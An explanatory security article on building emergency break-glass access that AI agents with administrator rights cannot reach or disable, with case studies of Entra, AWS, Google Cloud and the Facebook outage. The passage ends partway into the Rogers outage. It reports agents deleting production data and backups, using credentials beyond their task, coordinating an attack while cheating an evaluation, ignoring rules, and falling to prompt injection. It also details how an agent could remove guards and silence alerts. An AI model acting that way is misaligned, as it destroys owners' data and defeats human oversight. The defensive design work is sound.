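# Break-glass access that autonomous AI agents cannot reach or disable

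## What break-glass access is and why agents with administrator rights change it

Break-glass access is a prepared emergency way to gain control of a computer system when the normal way in fails or when its owners can no longer trust it. The name comes from the fire alarm behind a small pane of glass, which anybody can use in an emergency but not without leaving a trace. Break-glass access usually relies on the password or hardware key of a powerful account. *Break Glass* (Haber and Hibbert, 2018) describes checking out such a password "for use by a human user" after the traditional ways of getting in have failed. Google's engineers use the word more broadly. *Design for Least Privilege* (Barrett, Joyner and colleagues) describes a breakglass mechanism as one that bypasses the authorization system completely. This makes it useful in emergencies that nobody foresaw, but also worth stealing.

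An ordinary settings change can cause the emergency. Darshan M (2026), in *Locked out due conditional access policy*, asked for help on Microsoft's support forum on 6 March. The organisation used Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud identity service, and somebody had switched on a rule requiring multifactor authentication (a further proof of identity besides the password) before the administrators' own accounts met that requirement. No Global Administrator, the most powerful role in Entra ID, could then sign in, so nobody in the organisation could switch the rule off. On 20 March a forum moderator reported that Microsoft's support staff had fixed the problem. The organisation had no break-glass account; one exempt from the rule would probably have ended the lockout in minutes.

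That login rule belongs to the control plane, the services people use to configure infrastructure, including identity, permissions, networks and deletion. Microsoft describes identity as the control plane for users' access to applications. Someone who controls the control plane can destroy a database with a single deletion request, without breaking into it. Programs usually send such requests with a token, a string that proves the right to act and works for anyone or anything that holds it.

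Three more terms describe how organisations try to limit this power. An account has standing privilege if it holds its rights all the time, rather than receiving them for a short period on request. Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no single person or identity can complete it alone, as when a bank requires two signatures on a large payment. A channel is out-of-band if it shares no component with the system under repair. A telephone call is out-of-band for a broken email server, provided the telephones do not run over the same network.

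### The administrator that older designs assume

Older designs rest on a seldom-stated assumption that administrators are few, slow, identifiable and willing to be rescued. Microsoft's reasons for keeping emergency accounts reflect this assumption: a phone network or outside login service fails, the administrators' phones are all unavailable at once, the last Global Administrator leaves the company, a natural disaster takes down the networks, or every role activation needs an approver and no approver remains. In all five situations, a fault locks out an honest person, and no administrator is hostile.

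Existing guidance does consider malice. Microsoft also tells its customers to raise an alert at every use of an emergency account and to review afterwards whether it was legitimate, and Barrett and colleagues ask readers to imagine the damage they could do if they wanted to do something evil. But these safeguards work best against people. An email or text alert helps if the person reading it can act faster than the intruder. A team at Google might review the past week's breakglass events at its weekly meeting, which works because colleagues notice when someone they know does something odd. Microsoft recommends testing emergency accounts at least every 90 days, which finds accounts that have stopped working but offers little protection against someone who breaks one the day after a test.

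Google had meanwhile begun removing its staff's direct access to live systems. Under the policy as Google describes it, changes are meant to go through automation, safe proxies or audited emergency access, which leaves emergency access as the main direct way in for a person. Conventional automation follows procedures that engineers wrote in advance. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools and credentials without a person approving each step, and it chooses its own next step. If it inherits the rights of the automation or of the administrators, the old assumption is wrong in nearly every respect.

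### What changes when an agent holds the rights

Agents already hold such rights. The Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom write in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors". They advise organisations never to grant agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk tasks.

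Practice can be looser. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers on one team who had turned off human approval of each agent command because it slowed them down. Their machines also held credentials that could reach production databases, which serve real users. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted tables in production. Both were scratch tables the developers had planned to discard, so the company lost nothing, but no control in the set-up could have distinguished them from critical ones. This is a single anonymised case from a security firm, and it doesn't show how common the arrangement is.

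The most obvious difference is speed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running such systems, lists a forum thread about an agent that wiped a database on the hosting service Railway in nine seconds. A thread title is weak evidence for the exact figure, but the figure is unsurprising because deletion takes only one request. An on-call engineer could not respond that quickly.

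Agents also read files as part of their work, and files often contain credentials. Prince (2026), writing for the identity software company Okta in *Why AI agents must be treated as privileged users*, points out that some developers still write passwords and access tokens straight into an agent's source code or configuration. An agent may use the credentials it finds. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a collection of incidents from public reports, includes a coding agent whose user asked it for a demonstration account with realistic data. Without being asked, the agent used stored credentials to write a paid subscription into the production database.

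Controlled tests provide better evidence on this point. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported agent incidents offline. They paired each with a control version that lacked only the hazard blamed in the report, then ran current models in both. One test used a government health portal with a restricted area and a browser with a saved sign-in. The models entered the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of the 30 control sessions.

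A human administrator is only one person, whereas an operator can start thousands of copies of an agent, and the copies can act together without being told to. Wang and colleagues recount that in July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that one agent had opened, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The researchers recreated the first step of this on a small scale with 70 agents, half of which lacked a key they needed. The first request for help appeared on a shared board after 62 seconds. In a variant with an explicit rule against messaging other workers, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway, so a written rule is weak protection for an emergency account.

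Using many agents also undermines separation of duties. This safeguard depends on reviewers whose errors are largely unrelated, but Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Security Priorities* that agents trained on similar data probably share blind spots and fall for the same hostile inputs. An agent that approves another agent's change may therefore not provide an independent check. A human reviewer helps, unless requests arrive so fast that the person approves them without reading. Gekker and colleagues add that existing access systems are designed for humans with stable roles and fairly predictable habits. Many agents exist only for one task. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that when an intruder acts through a trusted agent's identity, the logs look legitimate, so they may correctly identify the agent without revealing the intruder.

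### Mistake, hijacking and unwanted aim

An agent with administrator rights can do damage for three quite different reasons.

An agent may simply misread its task or miss a hazard in its surroundings. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's production database during a freeze on changes. Wang and colleagues reconstructed the incident by asking an agent to fix a bug in a demonstration application whose tests share a database with the live site and recreate one of its tables. If the agent runs the tests to check its repair, which is a sensible step, it wipes 1,206 live records. Current models did so in about half of the sessions, but never when the tests used a temporary database. Explicit instructions do not rule out mistakes. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) reports that a developer told an agent to add code to a live service and modify nothing. The agent modified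 existing code, and it also added a software library without checking that the service could run it, which crashed production.

An agent is hijacked when hostile text steers it, such as an instruction an attacker has hidden in a web page or an email. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate gives an example in which a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has write access to everything, so it does both, and investigators lose their records.

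An agent may also pursue an aim that its operators did not set or would reject if they saw its consequences. The same guidance gives the example of an agent told to maximise uptime that disables security updates because they cause reboots. Such an agent could plausibly treat an emergency shutdown as a threat to uptime too. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had been looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation task they could not complete. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with open internet access and some safeguards off. Agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs, though AISI's *Incident Report* records no resulting real-world harm.

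Wang and colleagues found 199 eligible incidents, 63 from the whole of 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. Some of that growth must reflect wider use and closer press attention. Hostile instructions are the largest single cause, with 82 incidents, but most of those are demonstrations by researchers. Of the 72 incidents that did harm in the real world, 62 had no attacker and only 2 involved prompt injection. Agents left the scope of their task in 27 incidents. Of these, 21 occurred in AI companies' own evaluation environments, and 10 did real harm. Across all the rebuilt incidents, the five models tested repeated the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% in the controls. Those rates come from environments with a known trap, so they are a poor guide to the risk on an ordinary working day.

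Designing for mistakes first would leave gaps, even though these figures could be read as a reason to do so and mistakes are easier to prevent. When Wang and colleagues added a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, harm fell for all five models, and to 2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. But a warning works on an agent that would avoid the harm if it noticed the hazard. It gives no assurance about an agent that an attacker directs or that has an unwanted aim. A filter for hostile text would miss mistakes, because they contain no hostile text.

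Taking the emergency path out of the agent's reach works regardless of why the agent would have touched it. The control plane receives the same valid request and token in all three situations. Google makes a similar point about ordinary automation, which without a safety check can change production so suddenly that it resembles a malicious actor. Nobody knows in the first minutes of an emergency which situation they are in, so the design should hold in all three. Barrett and colleagues state the principle for people: "we must assume that any possible bad action or outcome can happen." Applying that to everything an agent does would make the agent useless, but applying it to a few accounts, keys and backups is practical.

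### Reach, disable, and how a recovery path fails

The recovery path is everything emergency access depends on to work: credentials, people, networks, login services, backups and alerts. The two questions that matter about any agent are whether it can reach the path and whether it can disable the path.

An agent *reaches* a credential or system if it can use it directly, or can find, reset, grant or otherwise obtain the means to use it. For example, an agent with no direct access to the emergency account still reaches it if the agent can read a configuration file containing a token with the right to reset passwords, even though no list of the agent's permissions mentions the account. One can work out an agent's reach by starting with what it holds, adding whatever those things allow it to read, reset or grant, and repeating until nothing new turns up. Salomon and colleagues use a related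 term, "effective authority", for what an agent can cause given its combined tools, credentials and network access and the controls that actually constrain it. In their account, a reliable block removes an effect from the agent's authority, but an instruction to leave something alone does not count as one.

To *disable* a recovery path is to make it fail by deleting it, changing it, locking it or breaking something it depends on. An agent can do this without intending to and without being able to reach the path. For example, an agent that could never log in as the emergency administrator may still be able to delete the account, tighten the login rule or switch off the alert. *Scheming in the wild* describes a small example in which a coding agent published harmful packages to a public software registry, and its user could not take them down because the agent had created problems with two-factor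 login.

With these definitions, a recovery path can fail in three ways:

1. *The path shares a fault with the system.* Ingram (2026), in *Global Administrator locked out after enabling Conditional Access*, did have a break-glass account, but it was shut out along with the ordinary one, apparently by the same new login rule, which demanded a certificate that nobody had. At Facebook in 2021 the backup network failed with the main one. No agent is necessary for this.
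2. *An agent can use the path.* The emergency credential lies within its reach, and the strongest account in the organisation becomes one more tool.
3. *An agent can block the path.* It disables something the rescuers need, as at the company PocketOS in 2026, where a coding agent deleted a database and its backups.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* warns that without working emergency accounts, a broad error in a login rule or a broken chain of approvals leaves an organisation with no way back in. Microsoft's standard advice is therefore to exempt these accounts from login rules that could block them and to make their Global Administrator role permanent. This prevents the same fault from disabling both ordinary and emergency access, but it also creates standing privilege with fewer checks, so security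 depends almost entirely on keeping the credential out of reach. Requiring several approvals before anyone can use the account would protect the credential better, but would give an agent more things to break. The exemption also needs protecting, because Microsoft suggests keeping the exempt accounts in a dedicated group, and an agent with permission to edit that group could put them back under the login rules in one request, without touching the accounts themselves.

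## Emergency administrator accounts in Microsoft Entra, AWS and Google Cloud

AWS and Google create an account with full privileges for every customer at sign-up. According to Practical 365, a site for Microsoft administrators, Entra ID has no built-in administrator account, so an organisation has to create its own emergency accounts. Microsoft publishes detailed instructions for this, some of which protect well against an AI agent, while others offer very little protection.

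### Microsoft's pattern, step by step

Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts, in case one is broken or unreachable when needed. Both should be cloud-only, which means they exist only in Entra. They should use a domain name that Microsoft supplies and sign in without relying on the company's own servers or an outside login service. An account copied into Entra from the company's own directory is a poor choice for emergency access because, although Entra blocks deletion of the last Global Administrator, it cannot stop somebody from deleting or disabling the original on the company's servers.

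Both accounts hold the Global Administrator role permanently. In many organisations, everyday administrators are only eligible for powerful roles and must activate them through Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management tool, sometimes with an approver's consent. The emergency accounts skip activation because the tool or the approver may be unavailable.

No individual owns the emergency accounts, so they keep working after an employee resigns. They also aren't tied to any employee's phone. As an alternative, Microsoft allows each administrator to have a personal emergency account, which makes it clearer who did what and lets people work remotely.

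The organisation then exempts the accounts from every Conditional Access policy, Microsoft's term for a rule that blocks or restricts sign-in. Practical 365 warns that without the exemption there is a circular dependency, in which a repair tool needs the system it is supposed to repair.

Because the account is exempt from these rules, its login method has to protect it. Microsoft recommends a passkey on a hardware security key, a small device that its holder plugs in and touches. It also accepts certificates for organisations that already issue them. The method should differ from the one administrators use for their everyday accounts. The keys go into fireproof safes in separate places, and authorised staff use them from a designated secure workstation.

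To set up the alarm, the organisation sends Entra's sign-in log to Azure Monitor, Microsoft's monitoring service, and creates a rule that texts and emails the other administrators whenever either account signs in. To run the regular test, which Microsoft also wants after any change in the IT staff, somebody fetches a key, signs in, performs an administrative task, and checks that the alarm went off and that nobody has registered a personal phone on the account. Practical 365 ranks the lack of testing as the top failure in emergency access. Organisations lock the credentials away and find out during an outage that the account has expired or been disabled.

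### The end of the password-only account

Until late 2024, many emergency accounts were protected only by a long password. Truesec's *How to Securely Manage Your Emergency Accounts in Microsoft Azure* describes this as typical of what the security firm saw. The practice was reasonable because a second factor can fail, and that failure may be the very emergency the account is needed for. As late as June 2024, Microsoft was telling customers to exempt at least one emergency account from phone-based multifactor authentication.

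In October 2024 Microsoft began requiring multifactor authentication from everyone who signs in to its main administration websites for Azure, Entra and Intune (its device management service). In October 2025 it began extending the requirement to command-line tools and to the programming interface for creating, changing and deleting Azure resources. The requirement explicitly covers emergency accounts and overrides any exemption a customer has configured. Customers cannot opt out, though they could postpone the second stage until July 2026.

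Some official guidance is out of date. *Enterprise users*, part of the Australian Signals Directorate's blueprint for government cloud systems, still exempts both emergency accounts from multifactor authentication and says to keep their details on paper, in two or three parts in separate safes. The password in those safes is no longer enough on its own. Microsoft expects an administrator who uses it to be prompted to set up a second factor rather than locked out. An emergency is a bad time to do that, and anyone else who had obtained the password would see the same prompt.

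The change improves protection against agents, because an agent may find a password in the files it reads but cannot physically touch a hardware key. It also adds a dependency, since passkeys work only while the organisation's settings allow them. If both emergency accounts rely on passkeys, an administrator who turns passkeys off for everybody disables both at once. Giving one account a certificate avoids losing both this way.

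The requirement covers user accounts but not service principals, the identities that programs use to sign in. It also generally doesn't cover requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs manage users and groups in Entra. An agent running as a service principal can therefore delete an emergency administrator's account without a second factor, even though the administrator needs one to use the administration websites.

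### What an agent with the same role can do

Microsoft doesn't allow an identity registered as an agent to become a Global Administrator, explaining that many powerful functions in Entra "assume a human administrator with careful intent". It also blocks these identities from several other highly privileged roles and permissions. However, Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) found that the block on powerful rights was incomplete, and found no restriction on making agents owners of Azure resources. More importantly, the block applies only to identities registered as agents. An agent that runs as an ordinary service principal, or inside a human administrator's signed-in session, has whatever roles that service principal or administrator has.

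An agent that holds Global Administrator by one of those routes cannot use the emergency account's hardware key, which is locked in the safe. But Microsoft's tables of what each role can do show that a Global Administrator can reset another Global Administrator's password, disable the account or delete it. Locking up the key therefore does little to protect the account, which the agent can still reach under the definition of reach. The agent already holds the same role and has little reason to sign in with the emergency account, so the greater danger is that it disables the account.

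Entra keeps a deleted account in a recycle bin for 30 days, and another administrator can restore it during that time if one can still sign in. However, a Global Administrator can empty the bin immediately. Entra refuses to delete the last Global Administrator, but this does not help if the agent is working through a user account with that role, because the last one left can be the agent's own account.

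An agent asked to clean up old administrator accounts could remove the emergency accounts by mistake. It would find two accounts with the strongest role, no owner, an exemption from the login rules and no sign-in for weeks, which would make them look like accounts it should remove. ASD tells organisations to disable accounts automatically after 45 days without a sign-in, and its sample logic has to include a line that exempts the emergency accounts.

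The agent can edit the exclusion group, the dedicated group of exempt accounts that ASD's *Break glass account setup* also uses. It can also create a new rule that blocks every user without exempting the group.

Microsoft advises monitoring both the sign-in log and the audit log, which records changes, but the alert in its worked example responds only to sign-ins. That alert may not go off if an agent deletes an emergency account, because the agent doesn't sign in to the account to delete it. The organisation needs further alerts for changes to the accounts, the group and the rules.

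An agent with the Global Administrator role can also disable the alert. The alert rule is in an Azure subscription, and Azure's permissions are separate from Entra's, but Microsoft's *Elevate access to manage all Azure subscriptions and management groups* describes a setting that lets a Global Administrator assign roles in every subscription. The agent could then give itself a role that lets it edit the alert rule. Azure records the use of this setting in a directory-level log, which is separate from the standard activity log.

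### Two guards that Entra offers

A *restricted management administrative unit* is a container for users, groups and devices. Only administrators with a role assigned specifically for that container can change its contents. Microsoft states that this stops even a Global Administrator from editing or deleting an account in the container, resetting its password or changing the members of a group there. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Launches Restricted Administrative Units in Preview* (2023) also reports that administrators with directory-wide roles cannot override the restriction.

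Global Administrators can, however, remove this protection because they manage the containers. They can take the emergency account out of its container, delete the container or give themselves a role within it. Entra records each of these steps in the audit log. After someone deletes a container, Entra can take up to 30 minutes to lift all the protection, but Microsoft mentions no such delay for removing a single account.

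The container protects much better against agents with lesser roles, because only Global Administrators and Privileged Role Administrators can manage containers. An agent that manages groups cannot edit an exclusion group inside one, and an agent that resets passwords cannot reset the emergency account's. Programs with Microsoft Graph permissions cannot change the contents either, unless somebody gives them a role for that container. If the exclusion group is one that can be assigned Entra roles, nobody can change its membership until somebody removes the group from the container.

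Even then, the container's restrictions do not cover the device policies that administrators apply through Intune, so an agent that manages the company's laptops could still make the emergency workstation unusable. Microsoft lists password resets and changes to an account's properties among the blocked operations but does not mention removing a registered passkey, so an organisation should test whether the container blocks it. The container also cannot hold login rules.

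*Protected actions* fill part of that gap. They let an organisation require an extra login check when somebody attempts a particular operation. Microsoft offers them for creating, changing and deleting login rules and for permanently deleting accounts, among other operations, but not for ordinary account deletion, password resets or changes to group membership.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use Protected Actions to Stop Attackers Hard-Deleting Entra ID Accounts* (2025) describes a test of protected actions. The tester required a strong login method for permanent deletion, then tried to delete an account permanently as a Global Administrator whose second factor was a text message. Entra blocked the deletion in both the administration website and PowerShell. The article adds that this protection fails if an attacker can edit the login rules, unless the organisation has also protected those edits.

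The test used a person's account, and the result might differ for two kinds of agent. Microsoft notes that Entra may not prompt a user who has already satisfied the check in the same session, so an agent working inside an administrator's session could get through without a prompt. Protected actions may also not stop a service principal, because Microsoft describes them as a check on users, and login rules for users do not bind service principals. If the check did apply, it should block a service principal, which cannot complete a multifactor prompt. An organisation should test this with a service principal before relying on it.

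The table shows what an agent with the Global Administrator role could do, assuming the organisation has put the accounts and the exclusion group in a restricted container.

| What the agent attempts | Without a guard | Guard | Can a Global Administrator undo the guard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the existing hardware key | Fails | The safe | No |
| Delete or disable the account | Works; Entra keeps a deleted account for 30 days | Restricted container | Yes, by taking the account out first |
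| Reset the account's password | Works | Restricted container | Yes, in the same way |
| Take the account out of the exclusion group | Works | Restricted container | Yes, by taking the group out first |
| Delete the account permanently | Works | Protected action | Yes, if it passes the check or can remove it |
| Create a login rule without the exemption | Works | Protected action | Yes, on the same condition |
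| Turn off passkeys for everybody | Works | Neither covers it | – |
| Silence the alert | Works, after it gives itself access to Azure | Neither covers it | – |

Administrators can require the same check for removing protected actions, which blocks the easiest way to bypass it. But a Global Administrator can manage other people's login methods, so an agent with that role may be able to give some account a login method that passes the check.

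The guards mostly turn one request into several, which slows down a person and gives colleagues a chance to notice. An agent can send the extra requests in seconds, so the guards only produce a better log, which is useful only if a copy goes somewhere the agent has no rights. I would give designers a blunter rule than Microsoft's guidance does, that no agent should hold Global Administrator or Privileged Role Administrator under any kind of identity. With that rule in place, the restricted container becomes a real barrier.

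### AWS and Google Cloud

A company that uses AWS usually has many separate accounts, grouped into an organisation under one management account. Every account starts with a root user that has complete access to it. AWS advises customers to use the root user only for tasks that require it, and to secure its recovery methods as carefully as its password.

AWS protects against deletion better than Entra does, because no ordinary administrator inside an AWS account can delete the account's root user or reset its password. However, AWS's *Best practices for member accounts* notes that anyone who can open the root user's inbox can reset the password. An agent that runs the company's mail system could therefore do so without any rights in AWS, and a hardware second factor may be all that stops it from signing in as the root user.

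AWS now lets customers remove this weak point from every account except the management account. AWS's *Centralize root access for member accounts* describes how the management account can delete the root credentials of the other accounts, called member accounts. New member accounts start without root credentials, and AWS blocks password recovery for them until somebody re-enables it. If a faulty rule locks everybody out of a member account's storage bucket, for example, a central administrator can open a temporary root session for that one task. AWS limits these sessions to 15 minutes and logs all activity in them.

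How well this works depends on which account the agent has full rights in. In a member account, there is no root password to steal, and the agent cannot change the organisation's central log. But if it has full rights in the management account, it can delete the members' root credentials, open root sessions in their accounts and turn off the central log.

The same boundary applies to organisation-wide policies, which AWS calls service control policies. They can restrict even the root user of a member account, but they do not apply to the management account. A policy that denies all root access also blocks the 15-minute rescue sessions unless it makes an exception for them. AWS advises customers to keep their workloads, which include agents, out of the management account.

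Google Cloud takes its users from a separate directory, either Cloud Identity or Google Workspace. The most powerful role in that directory is super administrator. Like Microsoft, Google advises having more than one such account, keeping them out of daily use, and protecting them with hardware keys, including a spare kept in a safe place. An agent with the super administrator role could do much the same damage as one with Microsoft's Global Administrator role. It could reset or delete the other super administrators' accounts (Google allows 20 days to restore a deleted user) and give itself control of every cloud project. It could also turn off alerts, but not Google's underlying record of administrators' actions.

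An agent that controls only the cloud projects is in a weaker position, because its rights do not extend to the directory that holds the emergency accounts. Domain-wide delegation can breach that separation, because it lets a program act as any user in the directory for purposes that an administrator has approved. If those purposes include managing users, an agent that obtains the program's credentials can reach the super administrator accounts.

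All three providers thus let customers separate running infrastructure from governing identities. AWS separates member accounts from the management account, and Google Cloud separates projects from the directory. Owning Azure resources gives no rights over accounts in Entra, although an owner of the subscription that contains the alert rule could still delete it. Agents can do a great deal of useful work with access to infrastructure alone.

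### Standing privilege or rights on request

Permanent emergency rights conflict with most other security advice. Microsoft itself tells customers to grant powerful roles on request and to have fewer than five Global Administrators. Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson (2025), in *The Data Enclave Advantage*, see no reason to make an exception for emergencies, because anyone who steals a permanently powerful account has all its rights immediately and keeps them until someone notices. They propose an emergency account whose only right is to request more. Several people approve the request, the system grants the rights for a short, fixed period, and the security team receives an alert.

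Their main example is weaker than the argument. Intruders broke into Microsoft through an old test account that had accumulated powerful rights over the years. Bistolfi and colleagues describe this as exactly the kind of access that emergency accounts have. But a well-kept emergency account isn't forgotten like an old test account, because its key is kept in a safe and every use sets off an alarm. The breach is a good reason to look for forgotten privileges.

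The argument for giving emergency accounts permanent rights is that administrators can be locked out because no approver remains, even without an intruder or an outage. If no approver has been named, Entra defaults to the active Global Administrators and Privileged Role Administrators. If every administrator is only eligible for those roles, no one can approve a request.

AWS's root sessions show that granting rights on request can work in emergencies, but they depend on the management account, whose root user has standing power. Whatever grants rights on request must itself have permanent power, so the dispute is partly about where to keep that power.

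Agents make permanent rights the better choice for emergency accounts. An approval system depends on a list of approvers, a service that grants the rights and a channel for messages, and an agent with enough rights can break any of them without touching the account. A key in a safe depends on much less. If the organisation wants more than one person to agree, it can use a safe that takes two people to open. Entra also partly forces this choice, because Privileged Identity Management cannot manage accounts inside a restricted container. Bistolfi and colleagues' argument still holds for everyday administrators, and above all for agents.

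### A program as the second way in

Two well-kept emergency accounts can still fail together, for instance when somebody creates a login rule for all users and forgets to exempt them. Some administrators therefore want a second route, a service principal with the Global Administrator role, because login rules for users do not affect it.

In *Service Principal as a 'Plan B' emergency access break-glass account*, Merill, a Microsoft employee writing in a personal capacity, polled LinkedIn and X users on the idea. Of 817 votes, 165 were for it, 327 were against, and 325 were "maybe". Merill counts the last two groups together as nearly 80% sceptical, but the "for" and "maybe" votes could equally be counted together as 60% who would consider it. The voters were self-selected, so the arguments in the replies are more useful than the totals.

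Two supporters had used a program's permissions to get back into locked directories. Merill adds that recovery through Microsoft support is slow, and should be, because staff must check that the caller is not an intruder. The owner of a free or developer directory may have no contract or credit card to prove ownership. One supporter also said that service companies that look after hundreds of customers' directories would struggle to manage hardware keys for all of them.

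Opponents pointed first to the credentials. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for workload identities* confirms that service principals cannot perform multifactor authentication and must store their credentials somewhere. Login rules for service principals can only block access, need an extra licence and cover only programs registered in the organisation's own directory.

Microsoft warns of a more serious problem, which is that an administrator who manages application credentials can add one to an application and then impersonate it. A mid-level role can therefore lead to Global Administrator. Restricted management administrative units do not prevent this because they hold only users, groups and devices, and the list of protected actions does not include adding credentials to an application. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* reports a related flaw, which Microsoft fixed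 in April 2026, that let holders of a role meant for managing agents take over unrelated service principals.

Merill leans towards yes for directories whose owners could not otherwise prove ownership, and towards maybe for large customers with good access to Microsoft. The suggested design keeps the program's private key on a hardware device that never releases it. It also sends alerts through several channels, and a separate system outside Entra's control checks that the alerts still work. This check would be just as useful for ordinary emergency accounts.

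The hardware device does not solve the problem that agents pose, because a service principal signs in without any human gesture and so suits an agent as well as an administrator. The organisation can set the device to require a touch, but this protects only the key on that device. An agent with the right to manage applications, which many organisations would consider routine, could add a second key that needs no touch. Where agents have that right, a service principal with Global Administrator rights is more dangerous than having no second route. A better remedy for the forgotten exemption is to make creating login rules a protected action and to test the emergency accounts after every change to those rules.

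## Facebook 2021: the backup network failed with the main one

On 4 October 2021 Facebook lost both its main network and the separate one its engineers kept for repairs. Networks can fail together much as two emergency accounts can when one login rule covers both. The failure began with one routine command. No attacker or AI agent was involved, but an agent with ordinary network permissions could have sent the same command.

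### From a maintenance command to a global outage

Facebook's data centres exchange traffic over a private fibre network called the backbone, which smaller facilities connect to the rest of the internet. The day after the outage, Santosh Janardhan, the vice-president in charge of infrastructure, wrote on Facebook's engineering blog that a command meant to measure the backbone's spare capacity had taken down all its connections during routine maintenance. Facebook's audit tool was meant to stop dangerous commands, but a bug let this one through. Janardhan did not say whether a person typed the command. *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, a news article in Communications of the ACM, attributes the command to the system that manages the backbone's capacity.

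The loss of the backbone then caused a second failure. To open a website, a device first looks up the server's numerical address through the Domain Name System (DNS). Facebook answers these lookups for its own domain names from DNS servers in its smaller facilities. Other networks can find those servers because Facebook advertises routes to them through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to share which addresses they can deliver traffic to.

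Facebook's DNS servers withdraw their route advertisements if they cannot reach the data centres, since that usually means their site has a bad connection. When the backbone went down, every site lost contact with the data centres and withdrew its advertisements. The DNS servers were still running, but the rest of the internet no longer had a route to them, so nobody could look up Facebook's addresses.

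The outage started at about 11:39 a.m. Eastern Time, according to measurements by the monitoring company Kentik cited in Communications of the ACM. ThousandEyes, which also used measurements from outside Facebook, reports in its *Facebook Outage Analysis* that the outage lasted more than seven hours. ThousandEyes took this as a sign that something beyond DNS had broken, because such a skilled team would otherwise have fixed it sooner.

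### Why engineers had to travel

Engineers could not log in remotely to repair the data centres, as they normally would, because the data centres' networks were down. The loss of DNS had also broken many of the internal tools they used to investigate outages. The out-of-band network, which was the backup for remote access, was down too.

Janardhan did not explain why the out-of-band network failed. The two networks much more likely shared a dependency than had unrelated faults on the same morning. The out-of-band network may have used the same fibre, for example, or looked up its machines' names in the same DNS. Either would mean it was not truly out-of-band. An organisation can confirm that its own out-of-band network is independent only by switching off the main network, or a realistic part of it, and trying to log in through the backup.

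Facebook therefore sent engineers to the data centres, which are hard to enter. The company had also made its routers difficult to modify, even for someone with physical access. The engineers needed extra time to activate the secure access procedures, and they could confirm the cause and restore the backbone only once they were working on the equipment.

Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) repeats a report that employees could not get into their offices because their digital badges had stopped working. Communications of the ACM, citing news coverage, adds that engineers could not get into the data centres. Facebook's account confirms only that entry to the data centres was slow, and does not mention badges. The slow entry resulted from a deliberate security decision, whereas a badge reader that needs the broken network is a circular dependency. The badge story is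 plausible, but because it concerns offices, it is weak evidence about what delayed the repair.

The loss of internal tools is better established, because Facebook confirmed it. CircleID's *Numerous Lessons We Can Learn From the Facebook Outage and Its Mistakes* (2021) quotes an employee who told NBC News that staff could not even use tools from other companies. Perhaps they signed in to those tools through a Facebook login service, though the employee did not say so.

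After restoring the backbone, engineers still had to bring services back safely. Individual data centres had reported drops in power use of tens of megawatts, and switching everything back on at once could have overloaded electrical systems and caused new crashes. Facebook's engineers had practised for this in "storm" drills, in which they take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. Janardhan credits the drills for the orderly restart. But they had never simulated the loss of the entire backbone, so some of the network survived in every drill, and engineers could presumably use it to reach the part that had failed. The regular test that Microsoft recommends for emergency accounts has a similar gap, because signing in on an ordinary day does not show that the account would work with the company's network down.

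### A safety rule that every site followed at once

The rule that took Facebook's DNS servers off the internet works well when a single facility loses its link to the data centres. That facility stops advertising its routes, so users' queries go to a healthy one instead. This requires a healthy facility to exist, but each site checked only its own connection, and that check gives the same result whether the backbone fault is local or global.

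One remedy would be to exempt a few sites from the rule so that some DNS servers always stay reachable, though those sites would sometimes give out addresses that did not work. This would not have brought Facebook's apps back in 2021, because the data centres still had no connection, but it might have kept some of the engineers' tools working.

The same thing can happen when an operator gives many copies of an agent the same instruction, such as to isolate any machine that cannot reach the company's login service. This is prudent for a single suspicious laptop, but if the login service failed, the agents would isolate every machine in the company, including the workstation that the rescuers need. Similarly, without its exemption, the Australian 45-day limit on unused accounts would probably disable both emergency accounts on the same day, because staff tend to test them together.

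Limiting the total number of actions by all copies of an agent helps more than giving each copy a better rule. In *Design for Recovery*, Joyner, McCune and colleagues recommend building systems that can roll out changes as fast as anyone might need, then adding separate controls that limit the speed to what current policy allows. In an emergency, staff raise the limit and keep using their everyday tool. For agents, the limit has to be in a system that they cannot edit. It might allow them to isolate twenty machines an hour in total and require a person for any more.

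Experts interviewed by Communications of the ACM were less interested in the audit tool's bug than in how much depended on the tool. "No single act should have this level of consequence," said Fred Cohen, a security researcher. Johnny Young, formerly of IBM, pointed out that an intruder could have used the same command to take down the whole network. Both comments rely on Facebook's short public account, and Janardhan may have left out other safeguards. Still, the command was supposed to take a measurement, so a manager deciding what an agent may do would probably have approved it as harmless. Assessing whether an agent can disable a recovery path requires considering what its commands can do when they go wrong, as well as what they are for.

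### Rogers 2022: the repair crew used the broken network

Facebook never named the component its two networks shared, but the equivalent fault at Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, is documented. On 8 July 2022, more than 12 million Rogers customers lost mobile, home phone or internet service. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the Canadian regulator, reconstructs the outage mainly from Rogers' answers to questions.

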